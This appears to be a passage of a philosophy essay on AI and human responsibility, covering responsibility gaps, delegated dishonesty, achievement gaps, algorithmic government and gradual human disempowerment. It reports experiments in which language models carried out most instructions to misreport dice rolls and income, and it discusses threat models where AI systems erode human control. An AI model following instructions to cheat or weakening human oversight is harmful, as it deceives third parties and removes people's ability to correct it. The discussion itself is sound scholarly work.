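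This reply works for risks that somebody knew about or should have looked into. It doesn't cover harms that nobody could have foreseen with reasonable care, but even when no machine is involved, we don't always find someone to blame for those. The law can still make the bank compensate Jill, because some kinds of liability require only that the bank caused the loss. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge and intention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. So the gap is probably narrower than Matthias feared, and organisations create much of it by giving the knowledge to one person and the accountability to another.

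### Delegating dishonesty

Matthias wrote about people who cannot foresee what their machines will do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines people who could foresee this fairly well but did not have to state it explicitly. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make a little money by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a machine to report them. In the second, which had 801 participants, those in the groups with a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two experiments had almost the same results.

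| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported them themselves | 95% |
| Participants told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Participants picked a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial had seven settings, which made it easier to be slightly dishonest with the dial than with an explicit rule. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. They think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars, and that people can more easily think well of themselves after turning a dial towards profit than after typing "if I roll a 2, report a 6".

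These participants still satisfied much of the tracing condition. When a separate group looked at the training examples, most correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave. Someone who turned the dial all the way to profit chose the goal and let the machine determine how to pursue it, and she is at least partly responsible for the lies it produced to achieve that goal. The dial's design made it easier for her to overlook this responsibility.

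Two further experiments compared human agents with AI language models that received written instructions. In the dice task, people asked their agents to cheat about a quarter of the time, with no evidence that they asked this more often of machines than of humans. In a tax task, they intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% against 85.0%). The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

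The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating most. The finding about human agents is less likely to become outdated. A clerk asked to falsify a return may refuse, and an employer who replaces the clerk with software loses that check unless the software's designers have built it to refuse such requests.

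### Nobody to praise

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a counterpart to the responsibility gap in "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021). A person achieves something when she brings about a valuable result through her own effort and skill rather than luck. If a system does most of the work, the result may be just as valuable, but it is less her achievement. They think this threatens an important part of what makes work meaningful. For example, a loan officer who used to take pride in spotting promising borrowers whom others had overlooked has little reason to be proud when a system picks them and he only clicks "approve".

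Blame and credit have different requirements, so a manager who answers for the system's bad refusals may not deserve praise for its good loans. An officer who approves a wrong refusal without reading the file is to blame for not reading it, but he deserves almost no praise for approving a good loan the same way, even though the applicant is just as well served. A system can therefore leave him with most of his old responsibility for mistakes and very little of the credit for successes. The people who design and direct the system may achieve a great deal, but there are usually fewer of them than there were officers.

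Another reply is that people can find achievement outside work, in sport, music or bringing up children. This seems right, and is similar to the point that people can exercise their mental and moral powers, which Mill compared to muscles, in other activities. But the reply is weaker if automated systems also take over much of what people do at home.

Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* extends the worry from achievement to moral life in general. A moral agent is someone who acts and answers for what she does, and a moral patient is someone whose interests others have to consider. Danaher argues that automation will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and so reduce them to patients. In Sen's terms, they would still be beneficiaries but would do and judge less. Danaher thinks this matters politically because liberal democracies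 depend on citizens who can act responsibly.

The philosopher Berman Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher needs two further assumptions. The first is that AI will turn out to be friendly or neutral, since it might instead destroy humanity. The second is that people will largely give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The dice and tax experiments give the second assumption little support. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. But reporting dice rolls takes hardly any effort, so their answer is little evidence of what people would do if they could hand over a difficult job or a painful family decision. People might also have to delegate reluctantly because their competitors do.

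### Rule by algorithm

If Jill dislikes how her bank uses its system, she can apply to another bank. When a government hands decisions to a system, its citizens may not have agreed to it and usually cannot go elsewhere. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that rule by algorithm can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions. He models the argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepts that some people may know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them the right to rule, because the others could reasonably refuse to accept their authority. Danaher's argument runs roughly as follows:

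1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in making them and understand how they come about.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms that few people can understand or influence.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions are good ones.

Under this argument, an algorithm could place every graduate in an excellent job and still govern illegitimately. Danaher considers two solutions. People could resist such systems by keeping them out of government, or accommodate them by finding ways to understand and take part in what they do. He doubts that either will succeed without endangering other things we value about public decisions. For example, resistance could mean giving up better results, while accommodation may require more of citizens than they can manage.

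*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations towards them. This is plausible, since few citizens understand the formulas that already set their pensions or insurance contributions. If Jill cannot find out why an office refused her a benefit, she cannot show that it made a mistake, and the office has arguably violated her right to a fair hearing. A clear explanation and an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision would resolve much of that complaint, even if the software stayed obscure. But she would still have no part in making the rule, so Danaher's concern about participation would remain.

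### How reasonable delegations add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize it. In their view, economies and states serve people's interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, who get most of their money from working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

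If AI systems do this work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers who are no longer needed gain little by striking, and people without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order they think is wrong, as many of the human agents did in the dice experiment, but a government that replaces them with obedient systems no longer faces that obstacle.

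This can happen even if nobody acts foolishly. Imagine that a hundred towns can each save £1 million a year by automating their planning offices. Each time a town automates, fewer people in the country know enough about planning to challenge a bad decision, which costs the country £3 million a year, spread evenly over the hundred towns. The town saves £1 million and bears only £30,000 of that cost, so it gains by automating. But if all the towns automate, each saves £1 million and loses £3 million. Even a council that understood this would be worse off if it alone didn't automate. Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

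Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could correct another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, they argue, citizens would come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. That would put them in roughly the position of the potentate's subjects in Pettit's example. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

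In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable as the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, but they have less and less say over any of it. Most measures of welfare would record an improvement, as the employment office's report did. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be a great loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its chosen ends. They also fear that it could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure even food or land. A welfarist can share this second concern without valuing control separately from welfare.

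### Was anyone ever in control?

One objection is that people cannot lose control of something they never controlled. Nobody decided what coffee should cost this year, and no official designed the whole of a modern bureaucracy. Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek regard the lack of central control as a strength of markets, because no planner could know enough to set every price well.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that implicit preferences, revealed in what people buy and the work they do, drive most of the economy. Of the two conditions of meaningful control, the coffee market does badly on tracing, because nobody understands the whole of it or answers for its results. But it does track some human reasons. If people stop wanting coffee, farmers will grow something else, and if pickers refuse to work for the wages on offer, growers have to pay more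 or find other pickers. The market tracks these reasons very unevenly, because a rich person's wishes count for more than a poor person's. If AI systems did most of the producing and an increasing share of the buying, the market might also stop responding to people's wishes. So although the objection shows that humanity was never the author of its economy, people can still lose the influence they had.

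In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and fight over it, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

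This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it may fail. They point out, for example, that a government with advanced AI might predict and stop protests before they have any effect. They say less about when resistance would succeed. But Jedlička does not claim that people will keep their influence. He thinks AI may bring major social conflict and that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, which leaves room for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

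How well institutions can adapt also depends on when they try. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision, so that people can notice a loss of influence while they can still reverse it. A bank that replaced its loan officers last month can ask them to come back, but after twenty years it might have nobody who remembers how to judge a loan application.
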